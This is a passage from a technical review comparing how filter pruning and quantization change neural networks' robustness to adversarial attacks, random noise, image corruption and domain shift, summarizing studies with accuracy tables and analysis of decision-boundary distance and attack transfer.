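| Network | Clean | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.1 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training, unpruned | 75.7% | 25.8% | 16.2% | 6.7% |
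| Own training, SR-GKP | 75.3% | 26.5% | 15.8% | 8.1% |
| Public, unpruned | 76.1% | 28.7% | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| Public, SR-GKP | 75.3% | 26.7% | 15.9% | 7.9% |

Pruning appears to improve accuracy under PGD in one network and reduce it in the other. The two networks started from different levels of accuracy, but after pruning they were almost identical under every attack. The most likely reason is that fine-tuning moved both toward the accuracy that this training recipe produces. If so, whether pruning seems to help or hurt depends largely on how robust the original network was.

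The public network shows the same drift after filter pruning by FPGM. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 points, accuracy under FGSM at 0.01 by 2.9 and accuracy under PGD by 1.8. A fair test would compare the pruned network with an unpruned copy fine-tuned with the same recipe.

### Pruned networks beside binarized ones

*BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion from Jordao and Pedrini. It reports that pruning at a rate of 50% harmed robustness to PGD on CIFAR-10, whether the pruning removed channels (in effect, whole filters), kernels or single weights.

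Pruning weakened networks that were already vulnerable to attack. PGD pushed both the original ResNet-20 and its pruned versions below 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, within five steps, and did the same to the ResNet-56 networks within ten. The pruned networks had kept most of their clean accuracy, which at this pruning rate suggests they were fine-tuned, so these results probably also mix the effects of pruning and fine-tuning.

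Their ImageNet results compare a channel-pruned ResNet-18 with two binarized versions. XNOR-Net has 1-bit weights and activations, and ABC-Net combines several 1-bit copies to recover accuracy. Both were trained with binary values rather than rounded after training. GenAttack is a query-based attack that combines and selects perturbations over many rounds. The table gives accuracy at the smallest budget for each attack.

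| ResNet-18 version | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 5 steps | GenAttack, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.0% | 12.8% | 17.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Channels pruned | 67.6% | 11.2% | 17.0% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| XNOR-Net | 49.1% | 7.6% | 13.2% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| ABC-Net, 3 copies | 59.8% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 15.1% | 25.6% |

The pruned network was 1.6 points less accurate than the original under FGSM, close to the 1.4-point gap on clean images. After five steps of PGD, it was slightly more accurate than the original. These results give little reason to think that pruning moved the decision boundary closer to or farther from the images overall.

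The binarized networks look far more robust under PGD and GenAttack, but not under FGSM. Between 200 and 1,000 rounds, GenAttack lowered ABC-Net's accuracy only from 26.0% to 25.6%, while the original network's accuracy fell from 16.4% to 1.3%. The attack may have stalled because few of the remaining images lie near the decision boundary, or because the network's scores change in jumps and give the search no useful signal. Vemparala and colleagues note that the straight-through estimator makes gradient attacks on these networks harder. Much of the advantage may be gradient masking, since the apparent robustness of other binary networks has often disappeared under better attacks.

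Vemparala and colleagues also ran DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on their CIFAR-10 networks, but they plotted accuracy against the number of steps, not the lengths of the perturbations, so their results don't give boundary distances. Jordao and Pedrini report accuracy within fixed budgets, as do Zhong and colleagues, so their results don't give distances either. Guo and colleagues estimated distances directly with DeepFool, but for networks pruned by deleting individual weights rather than whole filters. None of these four studies reports the curvature of a boundary or the angle it turned through. Kiselev's displacement and turning angle could partly fill that gap for filter-pruned networks before fine-tuning.

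### Pruning methods designed for robustness

Many researchers now build robustness into the pruning procedure instead of testing for it afterwards. In *Adversarial pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness and found 26 methods that do this. Fifteen prune after training, six look for a sparse network before the main training run, and five prune during training. Half of the 26 can delete whole structures such as filters, but only five of those are limited to whole structures.

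Nearly all of these methods rely on adversarial training before pruning, after it or both. SR-GKP is the only method in the survey that prunes after training and uses ordinary training in both stages. Any robustness in the other methods' pruned networks therefore comes at least partly from training on attacked images. Li, Meng and colleagues found in their quantization experiments that fine-tuning on clean images can erase robustness gained this way.

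Piras and colleagues also observe that the original papers used different attacks and setups, which makes their results hard to compare. They built a common benchmark and retested existing methods with more reliable attacks. They recommend AutoAttack, or an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, over a single attack with default settings. According to Barsbey and colleagues, the specialized methods showed only marginal benefits over pruning by weight size in benchmarks of this kind, including this one.

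Barsbey and colleagues also examined two methods that can prune whole structures, HARP and grouped kernel pruning. Neither is designed to limit row sums, but both produced networks with smaller maximum row sums than their baselines. Adversarial training can't be the whole explanation, because grouped kernel pruning didn't use it. The finding fits the theory that strong, concentrated filters are a weakness, though smaller row sums alone do not prove that the boundary is farther from the images.

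## Random noise and natural image corruption

Adding random noise to an image samples the space around it, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The error rate over many noisy copies estimates how much of the sampled space lies in a wrong decision region. This estimate needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort it, which makes noise a useful check on quantized networks. However, noise can miss a boundary that is very close to the image in only a few directions.

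### Why noise must be much longer than an attack

Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and D units away, and each of the n pixel values receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it. This component has standard deviation σ regardless of n, because the noise has the same spread in every direction. The whole noise vector combines n such components at right angles, so its length is about σ√n. If σ equals D, 16% of noisy copies cross the boundary, and the noise is about √n times as long as the worst-case step.

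In general, the share of copies that cross is Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turn this around to get the distance from the error rate:

D = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives a distance to the decision boundary of 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. On CIFAR-10, noise of that strength has a length of 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the boundary.

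Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level σ that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances to these errors were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its boundary was farther away than predicted.

Individual images can deviate much more. With noise of σ = 0.08 added to one photograph of a panda, a classifier labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", which implies a boundary 0.25 units away. The noise was about 31 units long. An attack targeting that label found an error at a distance of 0.19, but an attack that allowed any wrong label found one at 0.024. Compression could create or remove an error this close with almost no effect on the noise error rate.

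Curvature also affects the √n rule. Noise that moves an image D units toward the boundary also moves it about √n × D sideways. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about nD²/(2R). For the bend to be small compared with D, R must be much larger than nD/2, which is about 1,500 times D on CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues' theorem has a condition of this form, with stricter constants.

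They also studied partly random perturbations, where an attacker picks the worst direction within a random m-dimensional subspace. This reduces the factor from √n to √(n/m), so a subspace with only 1% of the n dimensions reduces it to 10.

Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, whatever the decision boundary's shape, the median noisy copy of an image lies at most −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate) from an error. If compression raises the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to 5%, this limit drops from 0.23 to 0.16. The limit applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image.

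### Most benchmark corruptions are large

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are copies of the standard test sets with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions at five levels of severity. Few of these changes are small. Raising every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1, a moderate change in brightness, moves it an L2 distance of 5.5. Bernhard and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner attacks fooled a full-precision CIFAR-10 network with an average L2 change of only 0.58.

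An error on a corrupted image shows that the image landed in the region of a wrong class, but it doesn't show how far the boundary is from the clean image or whether the boundary shifted, turned or became rougher. Heavy blur can also remove the detail needed to recognize the object. Domain-shift benchmarks go further and replace the photographs with different pictures, such as sketches.

A compressed network that is less accurate on clean images will usually be less accurate on corrupted ones too. To separate this general loss from added sensitivity to corruption, we can subtract the drop in accuracy that compression causes on clean images from the drop it causes on corrupted images. In this section, we call the difference the extra loss.

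### Pruned networks under noise and corruption

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a network they could remove before its error rate rose by more than 0.5 percentage points, a share they call the prune potential. They pruned in rounds and repeated the full training schedule after each one, so their results reflect the effects of both pruning and retraining.

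For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the prune potential fell rapidly to 0% as random noise was added to the images, although people could still recognize them easily. Most of the other networks tested behaved similarly, but noise did not reduce the prune potential of a Wide ResNet under any pruning method. Filter pruning generally had a lower prune potential than weight pruning.

The table compares prune potential on clean images with the average over corruptions of medium severity. The filter-pruning method is the L1-norm rule.

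| Network | Weights, clean | Weights, corrupted | Filters, clean | Filters, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 67% | 65% | 55% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 81% | 85% | 66% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 96% | 86% | 76% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 86% | 64% | 14% | 14% |

A prune potential of 0% means only that the lightest pruning tested lowered accuracy by more than half a point. Averaged over corruptions, the extra loss for ResNet-20 reached about 2 points with weight pruning and 3 with filter pruning. Adding nine of the corruptions to training and retraining restored much of the prune potential, though it stayed low for some corruptions left out of both.

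Liebenwein and colleagues also compared the labels that pruned networks and their originals gave to the same noisy images. The pruned networks agreed with their originals more often than separately trained networks did, and agreement fell as pruning increased. They infer that the boundaries stay close to the originals even after retraining. This evidence is useful because few studies have compared the boundaries of filter-pruned networks directly. However, matching labels show only that both networks put a noisy image in the same decision region.

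#### Which corruptions and images suffer

In an earlier study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) gradually removed individual weights while training ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The pruned networks were trained from random weights, so there was no trained original whose decision boundary pruning could move. The table gives some of the networks' accuracies, with those on corrupted images averaged over severities.

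| Test images | Unpruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned | Drop at 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 4.1 |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 5.4 |
| Contrast | 42.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% | 4.3 |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 47.5% | 44.7% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 12.5 |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 16.9 |

Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning greatly amplifies sensitivity to corruption. They report relative drops in accuracy, which look large when accuracy is already low. In percentage points, almost all of the loss beyond that on clean images comes from noise. At 90% pruning, accuracy falls by 4.1 points on clean images, by 4.0 to 6.0 points on the nine corruptions without added pixel noise, and by 12.5 to 16.9 points on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

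To find the clean images that pruning affects most, researchers compared the labels that 30 pruned and 30 unpruned networks predicted most often for each image. At 90% pruning, the two labels differed for 10% of ImageNet test images. These images were already hard for the unpruned networks, which classified only 40% of them correctly, compared with 81% of the other test images.

Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. Of the affected images, 44% required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Affected images were also more likely to contain several objects (59% against 40%) or to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%). They were no more likely to be blurred or otherwise corrupted. These results fit Kiselev and Rane's finding that label changes under mild quantization were concentrated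 among images with small score gaps.

#### When pruned networks do better

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, found that some pruned networks handle corrupted images better than unpruned ones. They compared six ways of removing individual weights from VGG and ResNet networks of several sizes, deleting between 50% and 95% of the weights, and tested the pruned networks on CIFAR-10-C. They did not test filter pruning.

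- Fine-tuning after a single round of pruning, and gradual pruning during training, lowered accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. Hooker and colleagues had used gradual pruning.
- Rewinding methods train the network fully, prune it, and then repeat the training. Some restart from the weights the network had early in training, and others reset only the learning-rate schedule. These methods moderately improved both clean and corrupted accuracy.
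- Two other methods, edge-popup and biprop, never train the weights. They search a randomly initialized network for a subset of weights that already classifies well. These gave the largest gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy.

In tests on images with added single-frequency wave patterns (L2 norms of 3 to 6), edge-popup and biprop lowered the error rate of a convolutional network with 80% of its weights removed. The error rate fell at nearly every frequency, by up to 50 percentage points. Fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised it by up to 10 points at some frequencies.

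The choice of method explains the conflict with Hooker and colleagues but not the one with Liebenwein and colleagues. The latter repeated the full learning-rate schedule after each round, as one of the successful rewinding methods does. Network size may partly explain the difference, since Diffenderfer and colleagues expect gains only if the original network has ample spare capacity, and ResNet-20 is small. Liebenwein and colleagues could remove 81% of the weights from VGG-16 and 96% from the Wide ResNet before accuracy on corrupted images fell, which is roughly compatible with the gains Diffenderfer and colleagues found.

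Repeated training may also improve robustness by itself, since a network pruned in several rounds trains for much longer than one trained once. The networks from edge-popup and biprop are even harder to interpret as compressed classifiers because they contain no trained weights. Their robustness therefore doesn't show how pruning a trained network changes its decision boundary. Diffenderfer and colleagues leave open why only some methods help.

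### Quantized networks under corruption and domain shift

*Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (Cha, Kwon and Lee, 2026) applied PTQ to ViT-B, a vision transformer, without retraining, and tested it on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The extra loss is in percentage points.

| Bits for weights and activations | Clean | Corrupted | Extra loss |
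|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 84.3% | 55.6% | – |
| 8 | 84.1% | 54.4% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 82.7% | 47.7% | 6.3 |
| 4 | 82.9% | 47.3% | 6.9 |
| 3 | 76.8% | 28.4% | 19.7 |

The 6-bit result depends heavily on the rounding scheme. Cha and colleagues used PTQ4ViT at 8 and 6 bits and AdaLog at 4 and 3 bits. With AdaLog at 6 bits, accuracy on corrupted images was 54.8%, 0.8 points below full precision. Most of the loss at 4 bits came from the activations, since AdaLog's accuracy was still 54.1% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

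Their measurements suggest why corruption and rounding do more damage together. Corruption reduced the full-precision network's logit margin from 3.78 to 2.05, while the rounding error in the later layers' activations changed by no more than about 3%. If rounding changes the scores of clean and corrupted images by the same amount, fewer corrupted images have a margin large enough to guarantee that their label stays the same. At 6 bits, rounding turned a correct answer into a wrong one for 3.5% of clean images and 11.8% of corrupted ones.

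The extra loss can therefore occur even if rounding moves the boundary no farther near corrupted images than near clean ones. But Cha and colleagues did not measure the sensitivity of the score gap, so we can't infer from the fall in the margin how much closer the corrupted images were to the boundary.

Corruption causes a further problem when activations are rounded, because the quantizer's range is set from clean sample images and corruption changes the values that reach it. In the 6-bit network, values in a fifth of the channels entering the rounding steps shrank enough to lose at least half a bit of resolution. Cha and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling activations toward their clean averages and spreads before rounding. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 6.7 points at 6 bits and by 3.8 points at full precision, so about 3 points of the gain were specific to quantization.

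#### Rounding only the weights

In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) studied classifiers for robots with limited memory. They rounded the weights of DeiT-S, a smaller vision transformer, without retraining or sample images. The accuracies on corrupted images below are averages over contrast changes and three kinds of noise at the highest severity.

| Weight bits | Clean | Corrupted | Extra loss |
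|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 79.9% | 34.0% | – |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% | 15.7 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% | – |

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues chose these corruptions because they caused the largest drops at 4 bits, so the extra loss in the table is larger than is typical. At 2 bits the network barely works even on clean images, so the extra loss is not meaningful.

They also used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and tested each network on a style it had not been trained on. At 4 bits, DeiT-S lost 4.0 points on sketches but nothing on familiar styles. This was the largest loss for any combination of network and style, and the next three were between 1.2 and 1.4 points.

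Their ResNet-50 lost at most 0.15 points in the reported results, but its file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB on ImageNet and not at all on PACS, so most of its weights evidently stayed in full precision. The small loss is therefore not evidence that convolutional networks are robust to rounding.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues used clean images to train a small correction to the final layer of the quantized networks. It recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points of accuracy that DeiT-S had lost under contrast changes. On the barely quantized ResNet-50, the correction raised accuracy under impulse noise from 19.7% to 27.0%, well above the full-precision network's 19.8%. It must therefore do more than undo rounding, and a fair test would also apply it to the full-precision network.

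Training history can matter as much as bit-width. Kuang and Wong (2026), in *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether a network's confidence distinguishes ordinary test images from images unlike its training data. PTQ to 4 bits lowered the detection score by 15.0% and 19.2% in two transformers pretrained on a very large image collection, but only by 9.5% and 12.0% in versions trained on ImageNet alone. These scores measure confidence, which can change without altering the predicted label.

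### Comparing pruning with quantization

Corruption benchmarks don't clearly distinguish the effects of quantization from those of pruning. Both can reduce accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones, and heavier compression usually increases this difference. But the pruning results come from convolutional networks that were trained during or after pruning, while the quantization results come mainly from transformers that weren't retrained.

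Hooker and colleagues applied 8-bit PTQ to ResNet-50 but tested the quantized model only on clean images. It took up about as much storage as a model with 70% of its weights pruned, not counting the space needed to record which weights remain.

| ResNet-50 version | Accuracy | Images with a different majority label | Classes significantly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 76.7% | 2,019 | 58 |
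| 8-bit integers | 76.5% | 2,093 | 119 |
| 70% of weights pruned | 75.0% | 3,073 | 372 |

The 16-bit row is a useful baseline because that format should change very few labels. Most of its 2,019 differences probably reflect variation between training runs. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would appear significant by chance alone. Compared with the 16-bit baseline, 8-bit rounding changed few additional majority labels, while pruning changed about a thousand more.

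Pruning and quantization may also do the most harm under different types of corruption. Heavy pruning made ResNet-50 much worse at handling pixel noise but did little extra harm under contrast changes. Rounding DeiT-S to 4 bits did the most harm under contrast changes, at 5.6 points, compared with about 4 points for each kind of noise. The difference could come from the compression methods, but the two networks also differ in architecture and training.

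## Studies that quantize and prune the same network

Studies that quantize one copy of a trained network and prune another avoid the differences in architecture and original training that make the corruption results hard to compare. Researchers still have to choose which pruning level to compare with which bit width, and that choice can determine which method looks worse.

### What counts as equal compression

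Studies most often compare the two methods at equal storage. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, define the compression ratio as the memory of the original network divided by that of the compressed one. Rounding from 32 bits to b bits gives a ratio of 32/b, and deleting a fraction p of the weights gives a ratio of 1/(1 − p). By this measure, 8-bit rounding saves as much memory as deleting 75% of the weights. Kuzmin and colleagues started from 16 bits, so they matched 8-bit rounding with deleting only 50%. At equal storage, the error in the weights is usually much larger after pruning.

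The two methods can also be compared by accuracy. Kim and colleagues define a compressed network's "compression equivalent ratio" as the ratio at which quantization alone would give the same accuracy. If quantization gives 70% accuracy at a ratio of 2 and 60% at a ratio of 4, a pruned network with 65% accuracy has an equivalent ratio of 3, by linear interpolation. This puts both methods on one scale, but the scale depends on the quantizer. A better quantizer keeps 65% accuracy up to a higher ratio, so the pruned network's equivalent ratio rises even though the network hasn't changed. A pruned network that is more accurate than its original may have no equivalent ratio.

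Whether a quantized network and a pruned one match in accuracy also depends on when accuracy is measured. Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, compared 8-bit PTQ with L1-norm filter pruning on a small Fashion-MNIST network. They set the pruning level at 80% because the 8-bit and pruned versions then had similar accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning (84.9% and 83.9%). Before fine-tuning, the 8-bit version had an accuracy of 90.4% and the pruned version 33.2%.

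Shen and colleagues' study of office photographs shows how much the choice can matter. They trained ResNets on Amazon product pictures from the Office-31 dataset and tested them on webcam and digital SLR photographs of the same kinds of objects. The table shows their results for ResNet-50. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the uncompressed network in the same experiment.

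| Version of ResNet-50 | Size | Accuracy, Amazon | Webcam | SLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit PTQ, not retrained | 23 MB | 87.2% | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| 10% of parameters pruned, retrained | 81 MB | 92.2% | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 53% pruned, retrained | 43 MB | 87.9% | −15.5 | −10.4 |
| 81% pruned, retrained | 17 MB | 75.4% | −49.6 | −45.8 |

The 8-bit network is similar in Amazon accuracy to the pruned network that lost 53% of its parameters, but the pruned network loses 8 to 15 points more under the domain shift. In storage, the 8-bit network is closer to the one that lost 81%, which loses over 40 points more than it does. Rounding looks slightly worse than light pruning. As with other domain shifts, these losses don't measure the distance to a decision boundary.

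Comparing pruned networks of the same size has the same problem. Shen and colleagues pruned several ResNets to 4.5 million parameters and averaged their accuracy over all six pairs of training and test sources. The pruned ResNet-18 scored 66.2%, the ResNet-50 25.2% and the ResNet-152 20.1%. Pruning had removed 60% of the ResNet-18's parameters, 81% of the ResNet-50's and 92% of the ResNet-152's.

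### Attacks on the office-photograph networks

Shen and colleagues also attacked the networks trained on Amazon pictures. Under a strong Carlini-Wagner attack, the original ResNet-50 got every image wrong, while the 8-bit version was 87.5% accurate, slightly above its 87.2% on clean images. The researchers attribute the 8-bit result to gradient masking, and their software could not compute gradients through the quantized networks.

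This leaves only one attack that worked on both kinds of compressed network. It needs no gradients and repeatedly adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The table gives accuracy at the stronger setting. The pruned networks are the most lightly pruned version of each ResNet.

| Network | Original | 8-bit PTQ | Pruned and retrained | Parameters pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
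| ResNet-18 | 31.7% | 44.8% | 16.7% | 60% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.9% | 47.0% | 40.9% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.3% | 58.0% | 55.2% | 10% |
| ResNet-101 | 64.4% | 61.9% | 56.2% | 45% |
| ResNet-152 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 52.7% | 27% |

Rounding raised accuracy in two networks and lowered it in three, which suggests no consistent effect. The 8-bit version did better than the pruned one in every comparison, although it took up less storage. Judging from the percentages, the test set had only about 280 images, so the smallest difference, 2.8 points, is about eight images. Salt-and-pepper noise, like other random noise, can miss a nearby decision boundary.

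Gradient attacks worked on the pruned networks, but the results seem to depend on how Shen and colleagues retrained them. Under PGD at about 1/255, light pruning and retraining raised accuracy from 2% to 12% in ResNet-18, from 0% to 32% in ResNet-34 and from 2% to 28% in ResNet-101. It raised accuracy only from 0% to 2% in ResNet-50 and lowered it from 5% to 1% in ResNet-152. The learning rate fits this pattern better than network size, which Shen and colleagues suggest as the reason ResNet-152 is an exception. They retrained the three networks with large gains at an initial rate of 0.001 and the other two at a fixed rate of 0.0001.

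Their distilled networks also suggest that training matters more than size. In distillation, a small network learns to imitate the class probabilities of a larger one. A ResNet-18 distilled from ResNet-50 kept 58.7% accuracy under the same PGD attack, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.4% for a ResNet-50 pruned to the same number of parameters. Gradient masking may explain part of this advantage but probably not all of it, because the distilled network was also the most accurate under salt-and-pepper noise, with 49.1% compared with 31.7% for the ordinary ResNet-18 and 40.6% for the pruned ResNet-50.

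### Filter pruning before any retraining

Thorsteinsson and colleagues are among the few to compare PTQ and filter pruning on the same image classifier before any retraining. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compressed it, and attacked it with PGD at 8/255. They also tested each version after ordinary or adversarial fine-tuning. They report a pruning level of 50% in related results for this network. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

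| Version | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7%, 57.2% | – | – |
| 8-bit | 85.6%, 58.1% | 90.8%, 4.0% | 84.3%, 57.2% |
| Filters pruned | 75.0%, 35.3% | 89.3%, 3.3% | 83.2%, 57.1% |

Rounding alone changed almost nothing, in line with what Li, Meng and colleagues found for another adversarially trained network. Deleting filters lowered clean accuracy by 10.8 points and accuracy under attack by 21.9 points. Of the clean images that each network classified correctly, the original still classified 67% correctly under attack, the 8-bit version 68%, and the pruned version only 47%. So besides causing more errors on clean images, pruning probably moved the decision boundary closer to many images that the network still classified correctly.

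This is the clearest sign in these studies that deleting filters can move a decision boundary closer to the inputs, but it comes from one architecture at one compression level. Rounding to 8 bits is also a much milder change than deleting the filters. A fairer test would lower the bit-width until rounding also reduced clean accuracy by about 11 points, then compare the two networks under attack.

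Three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the two versions' accuracy under attack from 22.8 points to 0.1. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced both versions' accuracy under attack to about 4% or less. Rounding continues during fine-tuning, so the 8-bit networks in the last two columns are effectively QAT networks.

In the larger experiments, which used Wide ResNets and vision transformers on six datasets and always included fine-tuning, neither method did consistently better. After adversarial fine-tuning on SVHN, the 8-bit transformer kept 27.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and the pruned one 17.4%. On TinyImageNet, the pruned transformer kept about 8 to 10% and the 8-bit one less than 1%. Thorsteinsson and colleagues fine-tuned the quantized and pruned networks with different learning rates and momentum. They also report two clean accuracies for the same uncompressed TinyImageNet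 transformer, 72% and 33%, which makes the TinyImageNet comparison hard to rely on.

### Brain signals and text

Two studies from 2026 match the networks more carefully, but neither uses images.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, studied small convolutional networks that classify electrical brain signals by which of four movements a person is imagining. They used weight pruning, not filter pruning, and then fine-tuned the networks. The table gives results for one network, EEGNet, averaged over nine people and three training runs.

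| Version of EEGNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| 30% of weights pruned | 57.5% | 23.1% |
| 50% of weights pruned | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% of weights pruned | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| 8-bit PTQ | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| 8-bit QAT | 57.5% | 22.5% |

Accuracy under attack is between 22% and 24% in every row. It is highest for the network with 70% of its weights pruned, but that network's clean accuracy is barely better than guessing among four classes, so it could not fall much further under attack. Rehman and Shafique therefore treat it as over-compressed rather than robust. The other versions are more informative to compare because their clean accuracy is nearly equal. Their accuracy under attack is also equal, so neither moderate weight pruning nor 8-bit rounding made this network easier or harder to fool.

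*Sirius-Tiamat* compares the quantized and pruned text models that changed the fewest answers within the same storage limit, without any retraining. As a substitute for filter pruning, it again removes units inside the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. The table gives the share of 2,294 answers that differed from the original model's.

| Size limit | Weights rounded | Layers deleted | Feed-forward units removed |
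|---|---|---|---|
| 700 MiB | 1.5% | 2.2% | 45.3% |
| 600 MiB | 1.5% | 11.9% | 65.2% |
| 500 MiB | 1.5% | 58.3% | – |

Rounding changed the fewest answers at all three sizes. The same 8-bit model appears in all three rows because it needs only 477 MiB. Below that size, deleting four layers and rounding the rest to 8 bits did slightly better than rounding alone. These figures are counts of changed answers on unaltered text, so they don't directly measure the effects of adversarial perturbations.

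After 12 of the text model's 28 layers were deleted, two epochs of training to imitate the original reduced the share of its answers that differed from the original's from 44.0% to 8.6% on familiar kinds of question. When only eight layers were deleted, the training raised that share from 2.5% to 5.8%. Fine-tuning can therefore move a network's decisions further from the original's when deletion has done little damage.

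### Do attacks transfer between the two versions?

Attacking each network separately shows how easily it is fooled, but not whether the two networks share a boundary. Transfer experiments can show this by testing whether a perturbation computed on one network also fools the other. If it does, each network has a boundary somewhere between the clean image and the altered one.

How close the two networks' boundaries must be for a perturbation to transfer depends on how far it overshoots the original boundary. Suppose both boundaries are flat and lie at distance D from the image, but compression has turned one by an angle θ. The turned boundary is then D / cos θ away along the shortest path to the original boundary. If θ is 23 degrees, this distance is 1.09D, so a perturbation that stops at the original boundary fails on the compressed network, but one that is 10% longer succeeds. DeepFool's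 perturbations barely cross the boundary, so small changes in it can stop them from transferring, while PGD perturbations with a large budget can transfer well even if the boundary has moved noticeably.

Testing each network's perturbations on the other helps to show which decision boundary is closer to the input. In the three-unit example, rounding and pruning both brought the boundary closer, so the original network's shortest L2 perturbation also fools the rounded and pruned versions, but their shortest perturbations don't fool the original.

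#### Weight pruning and low-bit rounding

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, ran an early test in both directions. They used a LeNet-5 trained on MNIST and a network about three times as large trained on CIFAR-10. They either pruned individual weights or quantized weights and activations, then retrained every version for at least 300 epochs, so the study covers neither PTQ nor filter pruning.

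As a baseline, they tested whether DeepFool perturbations transferred between two uncompressed networks trained from different random starting weights. Only 7% transferred for LeNet-5 and 60% for the CIFAR-10 network. Separately trained networks can have quite different boundaries near the same image, even with the same architecture and data.

Perturbations transferred well between lightly pruned networks and their originals, despite the long retraining. Those computed on extremely sparse networks no longer fooled the originals. The paper's conclusion contradicts this last finding, but its results and list of main findings support it. The extremely sparse networks had also lost much of their clean accuracy, so few people would use them.

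Quantization to more than 8 bits hardly changed the attack results. At 4 bits, perturbations transferred less well in both directions, except with one attack on LeNet-5. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to clipping, since their 4-bit format leaves only one bit for the whole-number part and caps large weights and activations at the same maximum. DeepFool also worked less well on the quantized networks because its small changes often failed to push a value to the next rounding level. Some of the loss in transfer may therefore come from failed attacks rather than a moved boundary.

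#### Pruning that targets known attacks

In *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*, O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) chose which weights to remove in order to move the decision boundary. Ordinary pruning removes the least important weights, whereas their method uses the gradient of the loss on adversarial images to remove the weights whose increase would raise that loss most. They applied it to four CIFAR-10 architectures, kept between 1/2 and 1/32 of the weights, and fine-tuned the networks for 40 epochs.

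When O'Brien Weiss and colleagues ranked weights across the whole network, the pruned versions correctly classified most of the perturbed images that had fooled the original. Accuracy on these images was never far below accuracy on clean ones. However, new perturbations computed on the pruned networks still fooled them. Pruning had moved the boundary away from the known perturbed images, but not away from the clean images in every direction. The researchers used perturbed training images both to choose the weights and to test transfer, so the method may work less well on perturbations of new images.

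Adversarial perturbations computed on the original network transferred reasonably well to networks compressed lightly with ordinary weight pruning. With further pruning, accuracy against these perturbations usually rose, then fell as the networks lost clean accuracy too. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues also applied 8-bit PTQ to every network, pruned or not, and found almost no change in clean accuracy or in accuracy under transferred attacks. Rounding to 8 bits therefore seems to have moved these networks' decision boundaries very little.

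#### Measuring transfer against a direct attack

Rehman and Shafique measured transfer more precisely, as the accuracy lost to a transferred attack divided by the accuracy lost to a direct one. A score of 1 means that both attacks are equally effective.

| Version of EEGNet | Original to compressed | Compressed to original | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights pruned | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
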